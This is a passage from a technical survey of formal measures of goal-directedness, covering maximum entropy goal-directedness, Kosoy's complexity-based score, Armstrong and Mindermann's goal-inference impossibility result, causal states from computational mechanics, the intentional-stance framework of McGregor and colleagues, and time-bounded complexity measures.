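| Optimal, 3-square goal | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4-square goal | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As expected, more random policies score lower. But at ε = 0.1, the reward that the policy follows gives only 2.4 nats, while a fitted utility function gives 26.1. This is probably because the policy slips as often beside the cliff, where a slip loses a lot of reward, as it does elsewhere. A Boltzmann agent mostly makes mistakes that lose little reward, so its average reward is this low only if it acts almost randomly everywhere, and then it predicts the policy poorly. A low score for a known goal can therefore mean that the system makes different kinds of mistakes from the model.

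Widening the goal lowers the known-utility score, apart from a small rise at four squares. More policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the full reward does. The best-fitting goal is therefore not the one the policy was optimized for. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, similarly notes that such a measure shows that some objective fits the behaviour, not that the agent has that particular objective.

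### Where the observer's computation enters

The definition of MEG places no limit on computation, but calculating it can take a lot. Each adjustment of β requires another round of soft value iteration. If one round takes 8,000 evaluations, as on the hundred-cell grid, 500 adjustments take 4 million. A Go program has a definite MEG with respect to winning, but no computer could finish even one round of the calculation. An observer could substitute a weaker planner, as at the end of the previous section, but a low score might then reflect the planner's weakness. MEG compares predictions based on a goal and unlimited planning with guessing that gives every action equal probability, which requires no planning and almost no computation.

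Searching for an unknown goal takes additional computation. In CliffWorld, the utility function fitted for the one-square goal scored 34.3 nats on average, less than the 37.8 for the true reward. If the class of functions includes the true reward, the best function in it must score at least 37.8. The network had 256 hidden units, more than enough to give each of the 40 squares its own utility, so the search probably failed to find the best function. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm guarantees only a lower bound when the class is a neural network. An observer with more computing power could restart the search more often and report a higher number for the same policy.

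The observer also needs access to the environment, not just a record of the system's behaviour, because the algorithm has to evaluate how other policies would perform there. In a gridworld, the observer can do this by running more simulations. For a system that acts on a market or on people, the observer would first need a good simulator.

### A reflex that scores like a planner

The chance baseline makes MEG easy to define, but it can't distinguish a goal-seeker from a simple reflex. A mouse that always steps towards the smell, without planning, has an MEG of 69 nats with respect to cheese over 100 separate trials, which is the maximum. A table listing a move for each smell, like those Orseau and colleagues used for devices, would also predict every move perfectly. With two possible smells and two possible moves, there are only four such tables, so specifying the right one takes 1.4 nats.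 The goal can therefore never outpredict the table by more than 1.4 nats, however many trials the observer watches. Almost all of the 69 nats reflect regular behaviour that happens to get the mouse cheese.

Changing the environment can show that a system is acting by reflex. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets colder, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still. To keep succeeding after such changes, a system would need some model of how its actions affect the world.

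Calculating MEG only in the changed environment does not reveal the failure. Suppose a maze delivers the cheese only when the mouse steps away from the smell. The reflex mouse now fails every time, but MEG is as high for consistent failure as for consistent success, so its MEG per trial is still 0.69. The version with a minus sign would reveal the change. So would a single calculation over both mazes, provided that the mouse can see which maze it is in. If half the trials use each maze, the reflex mouse gets the cheese half the time and its MEG falls to zero, while the MEG of a mouse that adapts stays at 0.69 per trial.

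MacDermott and colleagues leave this extension to future work. An earlier method by Kenton and colleagues, *Discovering Agents*, already identifies agents by whether they adapt to such changes, but it requires someone to label some variables as mechanisms. It counts the mouse as an agent only if those labels are included.

### Other environments and other variables

Even without a reflex, a MEG score applies only to the situations in which the observer calculated it. Two policies that differ only in their first move can have scores that differ by any amount, if that move takes one policy to a room where both would behave purposefully and the other to a room where both would wander.

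Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer can know an agent's goal and still be unable to predict what it will do. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned the effects of both. Its patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen, but the best treatment for these patients depends on which model the AI has. More observations from before the change cannot show which treatment it will choose.

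The choice of target variables can change a score just as much. If the observer omits the variable that a system is pursuing, MEG may be misleadingly low. If the target variables include the system's own actions, the imitation goal gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

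Their remedy is to allow only utility functions of variables other than the actions, such as states. This only partly helps in a gridworld, because the square where the agent lands usually reveals its move, and a flexible utility function can reward the squares on the agent's usual path. They also mention penalizing complicated utility functions, which MEG does not do.

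## Kosoy's measure: comparing the complexity of a policy with that of its goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has proposed a measure that does penalize complicated goals. It compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the simplest policy that serves the goal as well as the system does. A mouse that finds cheese by reflex scores about zero, because a very simple program could find the cheese equally well.

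### The goal that fits every policy

Under the simplest definition, a policy is goal-directed if it is optimal for some utility function and some *prior* (the probabilities the system assigns to possible environments). Every policy meets this condition, because every policy is optimal for the imitation goal, which rewards exactly what the policy does. A prior under which any departure from the policy is disastrous also makes the policy optimal.

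An obvious remedy is to require a simple goal and a simple prior. Description lengths depend on the programming language up to a constant, so the requirement has to be relative: the policy must be much more complex than the goal and prior together. But "the optimal policy for this goal and this prior" is itself a description of the policy. If the planner takes *c* bits, then

$$K(\pi)\le K(U)+K(\zeta)+c,$$

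where π is the policy, *U* the utility function and ζ the prior. With a goal of 100 bits, a prior of 200 and a planner of 300, even a perfect Go player takes at most 600 bits to describe. This is the same limit that the interpreter placed on the Bayesian test.

### Five resources, each with a price

Kosoy's first solution was to count computation as well as length. It treats a policy as a machine with a finite number of internal states that takes in one observation at a time and returns an action. A logic circuit computes each step, and a program generates the circuit. For a trained neural network, the program corresponds to the training code, running the program corresponds to training, and the circuit corresponds to the finished network.

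The complexity *C* of a policy is a weighted sum of five quantities: the length of the program, the size of the circuit (which stands for running time), the memory needed to run it, and the time and memory needed to prepare it. Length has a weight of 1, and some of the other weights may be zero. Circuit size and preparation time enter as logarithms because trying every string of *n* bits takes about 2^*n* steps. If time also has a weight of 1, searching for an *n*-bit string adds about as much to *C* as writing the string into the program.

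A policy π scores at least *g* if there is a utility function *U* and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that earns at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

$$C(\pi')\;\ge\;D(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+C(U)+g.$$

Here ζ₀ is a standard prior that gives simple environments more weight, and *D*, the relative entropy, measures how far ζ departs from it. The score is thus the complexity of the least complex equally successful policy minus the complexity of the goal and prior. It can be large because finding good moves may take far more computation than recognising a good result.

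Go shows how the weights given to computing resources affect the score. Suppose the rules take 2,000 bits and an exhaustive planner another 3,000. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹, or about 2⁵⁷², arrangements. Leaving aside the rule against repeating positions, a program could work out the best move in every arrangement in somewhat more than 2⁵⁷² steps. If each doubling of preparation time adds *p* bits and nothing else counts except length, the complexity of perfect play is at most about 5,000 + 572*p* bits. The goal accounts for 2,000 of these, so, ignoring the complexity of the prior, no Go player can score more than about 3,000 + 572*p*. When *p* is zero, this limit is about 3,000 bits, the length of the planner.

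Now suppose that 50,000 bytes of code train a Go player for a year at 10¹⁵ steps a second. The code contributes 400,000 bits to the total and the training adds 75*p*. The exhaustive program has a lower total unless *p* is above about 800, so below that value it sets the limit on the trained player's score, even though nobody could ever run it. These are only upper limits. Finding the actual score would require proving that no program with a lower total plays as well, and such proofs are notoriously hard.

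Kosoy says that nobody can cheat this definition by hiding the policy in the goal or the prior. This is right about the goal, but the formula seems to leave a gap for the prior. A prior could give half its weight to ζ₀ and half to an environment that presents every kind of situation and ends all reward the first time a policy departs from π. Its relative entropy is at most 1 bit, however complicated π is, yet only a policy that copies π everywhere does as well as π. A long table of random moves could then get a score close to its own length.

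### A version without resource limits

Kosoy at first thought that the measure needed limits on computation, but later withdrew this claim. The version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) uses ordinary Kolmogorov complexity:

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\Big).$$

The minimum is over all policies π′ that earn at least as much expected utility as π. *M* is a general-purpose programming language, and the system's prior is Solomonoff's universal prior for that language. An unusual prior requires an unusual language, whose full description lowers the score. This fixes the problem in the first version, because a language that favours an environment built around π has to contain a description of π.

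The earlier objection was that "the optimal policy for this goal and this prior" is always a short description. It fails here because no program can exactly calculate Solomonoff's prior, which averages over all computable environments. The phrase defines a policy but isn't a program for one, and only programs count as descriptions for *K*. AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, maximises expected utility under such a prior. No program does as well, so AIXI's score is infinite.

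In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a commenter suggested getting around this with a short program that tries every machine up to a certain size and imitates the best. Kosoy replied that the program could not identify the best machine, because measuring performance exactly also involves the uncomputable prior. Extra information would let the program approximate the prior but would also make it longer. Kosoy added that if the utility depends on only a finite number of steps, the optimal policy has a finite description and the score has an upper limit. A system whose only goal is to win one game of Go therefore cannot have an infinite score.

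Another commenter raised a more damaging objection, that powerful planners can be very short programs. A computable approximation to AIXI needs the goal, a fixed planning procedure and a number *n* that sets how long to search. Some enormous numbers, such as values of the fast-growing Ackermann function, have very short descriptions. With such an *n*, the program would pursue its goal extremely well but be only slightly longer than the goal, so it would score close to zero. The commenter offered this as a heuristic argument, not a proof. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and expects the unlimited version to be only a toy model. A realistic version would have to count computation.

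Nobody could calculate either version directly. Xu and Rivera point out that the 2023 measure requires a maximum over all utility functions and all universal machines. In their experiments, they replace simple goals with *sparse* ones, which reward only a few of the possible transitions between states. Sparsity is easy to compute, but it isn't the same as simplicity. For example, the goal "one point for every move to the right" has a very short description but rewards a large share of all moves.

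### Which claims have proofs

Kosoy gives no proof of the general claims about the two measures. Some are guesses, and Kosoy says others are easy to check.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The measure needs limits on computation to make sense | Withdrawn |
| AIXI has an infinite score (unlimited version) | Stated as easy to check |
| A computable policy scores at most its own complexity, up to a constant | Stated as easy to check |
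| Changing the programming language changes the 2023 score by at most a constant | Stated as easy to check |
| Raising the prices lowers a score by at most a constant | Asserted, with an "I think" |
| Policies from a random process score, on average, no more than about the complexity of the process | Conjectured |
| A policy that is AIXI for two goals shows the goals to be nearly equivalent | Conjectured, then withdrawn as stated |

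The limit on computable policies suggests an interpretation of the score, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The score depends only to a limited extent on the choice of language, which is an advantage over an older measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that averages a policy's reward over all computable environments. In some languages, the policy with the highest Legg–Hutter score repeats a single action forever because its prior makes every other action look disastrous.

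The claim about *p*, the weight given to running time, means that a system that counts as highly goal-directed when *p* is low should still do so when *p* is high. The limit in the Go example behaves this way, since it rises with *p*. But the constant must depend on the goal. If it takes 2³⁰ steps to evaluate a goal, adding 1 to *p* makes the goal 30 bits more complex, and the score may fall by as much. The conjecture about random processes also looks false for the first version if the gap in its treatment of priors is real, because a short program that fills a table by flipping coins would then routinely produce high scores.

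Kosoy gave a counterexample to the last claim in the table after a commenter's question. If a goal is changed only by giving zero utility to all histories that follow an action the policy never takes, the same policy remains optimal, but the two goals are no longer equivalent. Another commenter described two goals that both reward a long unbroken run of one observation but value its length differently. Under reasonable assumptions about the prior, always taking the same action is optimal for both. That policy is very simple, though, and its score is far from infinite. The commenter thought it would be hard to find a similar example with an uncomputable policy, so highly goal-directed systems may still have nearly unique goals in some weaker sense.

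### A wrapper for every policy

One commenter on Kosoy's first version objected that the imitation goal makes any deterministic policy count as goal-directed. A small wrapper around the policy can compute the reward with almost no added length or computing time. Kosoy replied that such a goal is about as complex as the policy, so the score is about zero. A high score requires a goal much simpler than the policy.

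The commenter replied that any way of shortening the wrapped goal also shortens the policy, because one can recover the policy by checking which action earns the reward, and asked how a policy could ever be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy agreed that this is impossible for the wrapped goal but said that it is possible for others. For example, the rules of Go make it easy to recognise a win, but finding the moves that lead to one takes a long search. The score is the highest over all goals, so a better goal can raise it above zero even when a trivial goal also fits the policy.

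Another proposal treats a short description of a policy as a sign that the policy has a goal. A table that gives a random action for each possible observation is about as long as the list of observations. A policy trained to leave a maze can be described much more briefly, by giving the training method and a reward function with a reward at the exit and a small penalty everywhere else. The same description works for larger mazes, whereas the table needs a new entry for every new square.

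The standard counterexample is a system that always takes action A. It has a very short description, but few people would call it goal-directed. The proposal's author agreed, mainly because the system does nothing to ensure it can still take action A if something goes wrong. A commenter suggested that the problem is that the goal concerns only the system's own output, and the author found this distinction useful for the example. Kosoy's measure gives a high score only to a complex policy with a simple goal. The system that always takes action A scores about zero, since a policy can't score much more than its own complexity. If the conjecture about random processes holds for the 2023 version, random tables also score low on average, despite their length.

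### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the harder problem of inferring the goals of people, who plan imperfectly. The observer also has to work out what mistakes they make. Even if the observer knows a person's entire policy and environment, behaviour alone rules out no goal, because for every possible goal there is some planner that turns it into that policy. An observer who acts on the wrong goal may do great harm.

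One might hope that the simplest combination of planner and goal is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd combinations are always among the simplest:

- a planner that ignores its goal and always produces the observed policy, with a goal that values everything equally;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the imitation goal;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a goal that penalizes exactly the observed actions.

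The proof extends the earlier argument about the imitation goal. A few simple operations turn any combination that produces the policy into any of these three absurd ones. In a language that can express these operations in at most *c* bits, each absurd combination is within *c* bits of the simplest possible one. Reversing both the planner and the goal also takes very little code, so describing someone as wanting money and planning well is about as simple as describing them as wanting to lose money and always planning in exactly the wrong way.

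Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the combination people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, seeing the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to specify the size of that difference.

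Counting computation as well as length seems to help little. The planner that seeks the highest immediate reward has to run the whole policy once for each available action to see which one the goal rewards, so with four actions it takes four times as long as running the policy once. But in a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, the difference is only 2 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a measure that adds the running time itself, which could make the difference very large. They avoid this by letting the planner read the goal's source code. When the planner recognises a wrapped policy, it runs the policy once and copies the result. They only sketch this proof, but the first absurd combination doesn't need this step, since its planner never uses the goal and takes no longer than the policy itself.

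Kosoy's measure excludes all three combinations without counting computation. If a goal values everything equally, even the simplest policy does as well as the observed one, so the score is about zero. A goal that rewards exactly the observed actions is about as complex as the policy, so its score is also about zero. If the goal penalizes those actions, the observed policy is the worst possible, so any simple policy does at least as well and the score is negative. The same reasoning excludes the person who wants to lose money. Armstrong and Mindermann look for the pair with the smallest total complexity, whereas Kosoy looks for the goal whose complexity is furthest below that of the simplest policy that serves it as well as the system does.

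This works because the measure attributes to a system only goals that it serves well. That is an assumption about rationality, of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative* because nobody can learn it from behaviour alone. Kosoy explicitly disagrees with their conclusion in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, but expects to be able to infer a goal more or less perfectly only as the score approaches infinity. At lower scores, an AI that pursued the inferred goal might lose more from errors in that goal than it gained from better planning. The problem remains for biased and forgetful people, the case that Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

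### Hard to match, easy to predict

Kosoy's score depends on how hard it is to do as well as a system, not on how hard it is to predict the system. But an observer who could predict every move of a Go player with little computation could also make those moves, and so match the player with little computation. If a system has a high score under a given weighting of computational resources, predicting it exactly must therefore take a lot of resources under that weighting, whether or not the observer uses a goal. The goal may still help with rougher predictions. A weak player who knows that a champion wants to win can predict the result of the game and rule out many bad moves, without being able to play like the champion.

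Knowing an agent's goal can also help a lot with prediction when the agent is easy to match. In the gridworld example, knowing that the seeker wanted the red balloon saved 294 bits over 200 moves compared with the best table. The seeker is still easy to match, because a simple planner needs only 8,000 evaluations to find the best moves. With the weight on computation set to 1, those evaluations add just 13 bits to the score, and almost all the rest comes from the planner's length. A longer record would increase the saving in prediction without making the seeker harder to match.

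## Causal states: the smallest model that predicts a process

To predict a system, an observer has to remember the parts of its past that are relevant to its future. Since about 1989, the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed a theory of how much the observer has to remember. They call it *computational mechanics* because it describes how a process stores and transforms information. The theory doesn't use the concept of a goal, and its results don't depend on the choice of programming language.

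### Sorting pasts by their futures

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, start with a process that emits one symbol at each step and whose probabilities stay the same over time. The observer knows these probabilities exactly, has seen the whole past and wants to predict the whole future. Much of the past usually makes no difference. Two pasts $\overleftarrow{s}$ and $\overleftarrow{s}'$ belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future $\overrightarrow{S}$:

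$$P(\overrightarrow{S}\mid\overleftarrow{s})=P(\overrightarrow{S}\mid\overleftarrow{s}').$$

An observer who knows the causal state needs no other information about the past to predict the process. The observer can also update the state without looking back, because the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. If two pasts imply the same probabilities for every future, they do so for the futures that begin with a 1, so they still imply the same probabilities after a 1 appears. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's *ε-machine*.

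Suppose a process emits 0s and 1s. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0, it is always 1. The next symbol depends only on the last one, so there are two causal states: A, for pasts that end in 1, and B, for pasts that end in 0. The process moves from A to B half the time and always returns from B to A, so A has probability 2/3 and B has probability 1/3.

The *statistical complexity* of a process is the entropy of its causal states,

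$$C_\mu=-\sum_i P(S_i)\log_2 P(S_i),$$

which is the average amount of memory, in bits, that the best predictor carries from one step to the next. In the example, it is 0.918 bits, slightly less than the one bit for two equally common states. The process also produces new randomness that no memory can predict. It produces 1 bit in state A and none in state B, an average of 2/3 bit per step. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, print 0.918 for this second quantity as well, but their own formula gives 2/3.

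| Process | Causal states | Memory (bits) | New randomness (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 in strict alternation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Never two 0s in a row | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| 1s only in blocks of even length | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 |

A long record of coin tosses has nearly the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, but a coin has a statistical complexity of zero because past tosses don't help to predict the next one. The last process in the table shows that a causal state can summarise an unlimited stretch of the past. To predict this process, an observer needs only one yes-or-no fact, whether the current block of 1s has an even length so far, even though the block may have started arbitrarily long ago.

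### Why no smaller predictor does as well

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other way of sorting pasts into groups, where the observer remembers only which group the past belongs to. They prove three theorems:

- No grouping predicts better than the causal states, which predict as well as the complete past.
- Any grouping that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory.
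- A grouping that equals the causal states in both respects is the same grouping, except perhaps for pasts that have probability zero.

In the proof, grouping pasts from different causal states raises the observer's expected log loss, because the observer has to predict with an average of different sets of probabilities. In the process without consecutive 0s, an observer who merges A and B can only give each symbol its overall probability, 2/3 for a 1 and 1/3 for a 0. Its loss is 0.918 bits per step, against 0.667 for an observer who tracks the state. So a grouping that predicts as well as possible may split causal states but never merge them, and splitting them wastes memory. For example, an observer who remembers the last two symbols distinguishes three equally common pasts (11, 01 and 10). This observer stores 1.58 bits instead of 0.918 and predicts no better.

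The theorems concern futures of every length, and an observer that needs to predict less than that can sometimes use less memory. The sequence 001001001… has three causal states, one for each phase of the cycle, and a statistical complexity of 1.58 bits. An observer that predicts only the next symbol can merge the two phases that come before a 0 and store 0.918 bits. The theorems also assume exact probabilities, but an observer with a finite record has to estimate the states from data.

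Many predictors remember something about the past without tracking every causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield suggest that each process has a "prediction frontier", which gives the simplest machine for each level of accuracy, but they leave its shape as an open question. This frontier would show how well an observer can predict on a given budget, though the budget would include only memory.

### A Go player with no memory

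Barnett and Crutchfield extend the theory to systems that respond to inputs. A past now consists of inputs and outputs, and two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs whatever inputs come next. The resulting machine is an *ε-transducer*. For example, a channel that receives 0s and 1s and repeats its previous input has two causal states. Its average memory depends on the inputs, and is 1 bit if they are fair coin tosses and 0 bits if they are all 1s.

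A policy that plays a board game by choosing each move from the current position alone has a single causal state, so its statistical complexity is zero. The position here includes any information about earlier moves that the rules depend on, as they do for castling in chess. Once the observer knows which positions come up, the policy's past makes no difference to the probabilities of its moves. This holds for a player that moves at random, a trained neural network and a perfect Go player whose moves no computer could work out. The causal state includes a list of move probabilities for every position, but statistical complexity measures neither the length of the list nor the computation needed to fill it in.

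In the gridworld, statistical complexity ranks the two invented systems in the wrong order for a measure of goal-directedness. The wall-follower has to remember its last move to "keep going", so it has four causal states and uses up to 2 bits. The seeker uses 0 bits if its input is the whole grid, including its own position. If its input were only the kind of cell ahead, it would have to keep track of its position, which takes up to 6.6 bits on a grid of a hundred cells, even though its goal would be the same. A traffic light that repeats a 60-second cycle has no goal, but it has 60 causal states, one for each second, and a statistical complexity of 5.9 bits.

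The statistical complexity also depends on which inputs the observer chooses. If the observer records only the moves in a series of Go games and treats them as one long sequence, past moves become relevant again because they determine the position. The causal states then correspond roughly to board positions, and the statistical complexity could be anything up to about 572 bits. The players haven't changed, but the observer now has to remember the position instead of receiving it as an input.

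Statistical complexity measures memory, which a system may need whether or not it has a goal. It also leaves out the computation within each step, which makes a Go player hard to predict.

### When a model outgrows its observer

The observer in these theorems can handle any number of causal states, even infinitely many. In *The Calculi of Emergence*, Crutchfield (1994) considers observers with limited data, memory and time. He argues that what an observer finds ordered, random or complex depends on how much of these resources it has, even more on how it organises them, and above all on the class of models it uses.

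Crutchfield's simplest example is a source with two hidden states. At each step, it stays in its current state or switches to the other with equal probability. It emits a 0 when it switches from the second state to the first, and a 1 otherwise. The observer sees only these symbols. If the observer could see the hidden states, their sequence would be equivalent to fair coin tosses, with one causal state and no memory.

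After a 0, the source must be in its first state. Suppose *n* 1s have followed. The source can produce them in *n* + 1 equally likely ways: it never switched, or it switched once, at any of the *n* steps. All but one of these ways leave it in the second state, from which it emits a 0 half the time. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is therefore

$$\frac{n}{2(n+1)},$$

or 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. Each value of *n* gives a different prediction, so this two-state source has infinitely many causal states. The theorems don't rule out a smaller hidden mechanism, because they concern what an observer can work out from the past. A predictor of this source needs about 2.7 bits of memory on average, although the source's own hidden state amounts to only 1 bit.

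No observer could store an infinite list of states and transitions, but an observer can move to a more powerful class of models. In Crutchfield's solution, a machine with one state and a counter describes the whole process. The counter goes up by one after each 1 and returns to zero after a 0. Crutchfield calls the move to a more powerful class *innovation*. It happens when an observer's resources can no longer support the large models, often collections of special cases, that the old class requires. The same move works at the onset of chaos in the logistic map, a simple equation that can produce both regular cycles and apparently random behaviour. The number of states there grows without limit as the observer examines longer sequences, but a finite machine that repeatedly rewrites two strings can generate all of the sequences.

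The counter shortens the model's description but doesn't reduce the memory that the observer carries between steps. Storing *n* still takes 2.7 bits on average, because the causal states are the same as before. Instead of innovating, an observer with room for only four states could track *n* = 0, 1 and 2 separately and merge all higher values. Its log loss would rise by less than a thousandth of a bit per step. A tiny budget is therefore enough for almost perfect prediction, even though the exact model has infinitely many states, so a budgeted measure should record the loss at each budget and not just the size of the exact model.

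Crutchfield's examples don't involve goals, but an observer that runs out of memory might add a goal to its model for the same reason that it adds a counter. A table of moves for Go needs an entry for every position, which makes it too large for any memory, while a program containing the rules and an exhaustive planner is short. However, a trained neural network takes far less memory than the table too, and an observer can run it without ascribing a goal to anything. Running out of memory is therefore a reason to change the class of models, but it doesn't show that the new class has to include goals. Showing that would require comparing the best agent model with the best device model of any kind that fits the same budget. The budget would also have to limit time, because the exhaustive planner is short but takes too long to run.

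### A goal as a hidden success signal

Each causal state gives probabilities for everything the system might do from then on. McGregor and colleagues have an observer ascribe beliefs and goals to a similar object, which they call a *transducer*. A transducer gives probabilities for its next output and, after each combination of output and input, turns into another transducer. Unlike in computational mechanics, the probabilities can change over time.

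The observer pairs the system with an imagined environment, which receives the system's actions and returns observations. At each step, this environment may also emit a success signal that the system never receives. The system's supposed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. McGregor and colleagues call such an environment a *teleo-environment*. It represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it wants, and it may be nothing like the system's real environment. The observer may ascribe any teleo-environment for which the system's policy is optimal.

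As the system acts and observes, the observer has to update the beliefs it ascribes to the system. McGregor and colleagues show with an example that ordinary Bayesian updating can go wrong here. With probability 0.9, the first step succeeds and leads to a room where only action A can succeed. Otherwise, it fails and leads to a room where only action B can. The system can't tell the rooms apart. If A and B always work in the right room, choosing A gives at least one success with probability 0.9, while choosing B guarantees one. B is therefore optimal, even though the system is probably in the room where A works.

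An observer who updated only on what the system had seen would wrongly expect A. To get the right answer, the observer must also assume that success has not happened yet, even if it has, because later actions matter only before success. McGregor and colleagues call this rule *value-laden filtering*. Under this rule, an optimal policy remains optimal for the updated teleo-environment after any history that was possible without success.

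McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the mathematical companion to that work, prove this by splicing policies. Suppose that after some history the rest of an optimal policy were no longer optimal for the updated teleo-environment. A new policy could then copy the old one except after that history, where it would switch to something better. The new policy would have a higher overall chance of success, so the old one could not have been optimal. They also show that the observer can avoid the unusual update rule by ascribing a modified environment in which success occurs at most once. Every policy has the same chance of success there as in the original environment, and ordinary Bayesian updating works.

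### Every deterministic system is the best at something

Every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some imagined environment and goal. The companion paper also proves that no policy that sometimes acts at random has this property. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs. At least one of them therefore does at least as well, so the random policy can't be the only optimal one.

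For a deterministic policy, the proof builds a testing environment that signals success with probability 3/4 at each step until the system departs from the policy, and never afterwards. The policy itself eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of departing before its first success, after which it can never succeed. This chance can be very small, but any chance of failure makes a policy suboptimal. For example, a policy that departs only on the tenth move fails with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million.

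A random policy can also be optimal, for instance when nothing the system does affects success, but then every policy is optimal. So every system is optimal for some goal. Whether some goal makes a system's policy the only optimal one depends on whether the system is deterministic or random, not on whether it is an agent or a device.

The testing environment, like the imitation goal, contains a copy of the policy, so a penalty on description length would rule it out. McGregor and colleagues have no such penalty, and they call a way to rank ascriptions a crucial missing component. Dennett argued that predicting by goals works much better for some systems than for others. With McGregor and colleagues' framework, an observer can work out which goals are consistent with a system's behaviour, but not which of them would help to predict it.

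They do examine what happens when the system has limited memory. In a version of a classic puzzle, an absent-minded driver wants to take the second of several identical motorway exits, but can't remember whether any have gone by. Always continuing or always turning is certain to fail. A driver who continues with probability *p* at every exit succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 1/4, when *p* is one half. The only optimal policy for a driver without memory is therefore random, whereas some deterministic policy is always optimal when policies are unrestricted.

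The update rule fails for this driver as well. After the driver passes the first exit, the updated goal is to turn at the next one. The coin-tossing driver does so half the time, and a memoryless driver who turned more often would do better at this. The splicing argument doesn't apply here, because a driver would need memory to recognise the history after which it should switch policies. McGregor and colleagues describe a similar failure for any fixed number of memory states, although part of their argument is informal.

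Limiting the system's memory still doesn't limit its computation, because the limit doesn't include the work of turning an input into an action. In this framework, a system acts before it receives the current input, so a Go player that considers only the latest position has to store its next move, but nothing else. That takes at most 362 memory states, one for each point on the board and one for passing, whether the player is perfect or always takes the first empty point.

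McGregor and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their framework, which can't distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, because both describe the same state of the world. A person may hold the first belief without having worked out the second. The researchers suggest that explaining an agent's delays and errors requires an account of how the agent processes information in such cases.

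## Structure visible to an observer with limited compute

Causal states show how much an observer has to remember, but not how much it has to calculate. Putting a time limit on the programs that describe or predict the data accounts for calculation as well. *Epiplexity*, a measure introduced in 2026, uses such a limit to separate the regularities that an observer can find within it from whatever still looks random to that observer.

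### Short programs with a deadline

*Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that finishes in time. If the limit for a string *x* is *t*(|*x*|) steps, where |*x*| is its length, then

$$K^t(x)=\min\{|p| : p \text{ prints } x \text{ within } t(|x|)\text{ steps}\}.$$

Leonid Levin's version has no fixed limit, but adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

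$$Kt(x)=\min_p\big(|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)\big).$$

The newer speed prior penalizes a program *p* that runs for *t* steps by |*p*| + log₂ *t*, and *Kt* is the smallest such penalty among programs that output *x*. It also limits how long a search takes with no prior knowledge of *x*. Schmidhuber's procedure runs all programs in phases, and the maximum length of a phase doubles each time. A program finishes in phase |*p*| + log₂ *t*, so the search produces *x* within about 2 × 2^(*Kt*) steps. If the program with the smallest penalty is 10 bits long and runs for 1,000 steps, the limit is about two million steps.

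*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives an example in which length and time trade off exactly. A checking program accepts only the string of *n* ones. A search procedure receives the first bits of the string as a hint and tests every possible ending in numerical order, so it reaches the right one last. With time for *w* tests, it needs a hint of *n* − log₂ *w* bits, rounded up. If *n* is 40, it needs all 40 bits with time for one test, 30 bits with time for 1,024 tests, and none with time for about a trillion. A cleverer procedure might be faster.

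Sunehag calls the length of the shortest sufficient hint *work-bounded complexity*. This length depends on what the system has already stored. A chess engine with a table of solved endgames can find a winning move with little work, although generating the table took a lot of work. The table has a short description, because the rules of chess and of optimal play determine every entry. A random string, by contrast, has a long description, but producing the string from it takes hardly any work.

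### Information that a predictor can use

In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of how much one variable tells a restricted class of predictors about another. This *usable information*, or *V-information*, is defined for a family *V* of predictors, such as all those that run within a time limit. It is the number of bits by which knowing *X* lowers the log loss of the family's best prediction of *Y*:

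$$I_V(X\to Y)=\min_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f(Y)]-\min_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f(Y\mid X)].$$

If *V* contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's *mutual information*. Suppose *Y* is a random message of 1,000 bits and *X* is the same message encrypted with a public key. An observer with unlimited time could work out the private key, so *X* gives that observer all 1,000 bits about *Y*. If the encryption is secure, *X* gives almost none to an observer limited to fast programs. Decrypting *X* would make the 1,000 bits usable to the limited observer, whereas in Shannon's theory no processing of *X* can increase its information about *Y*.

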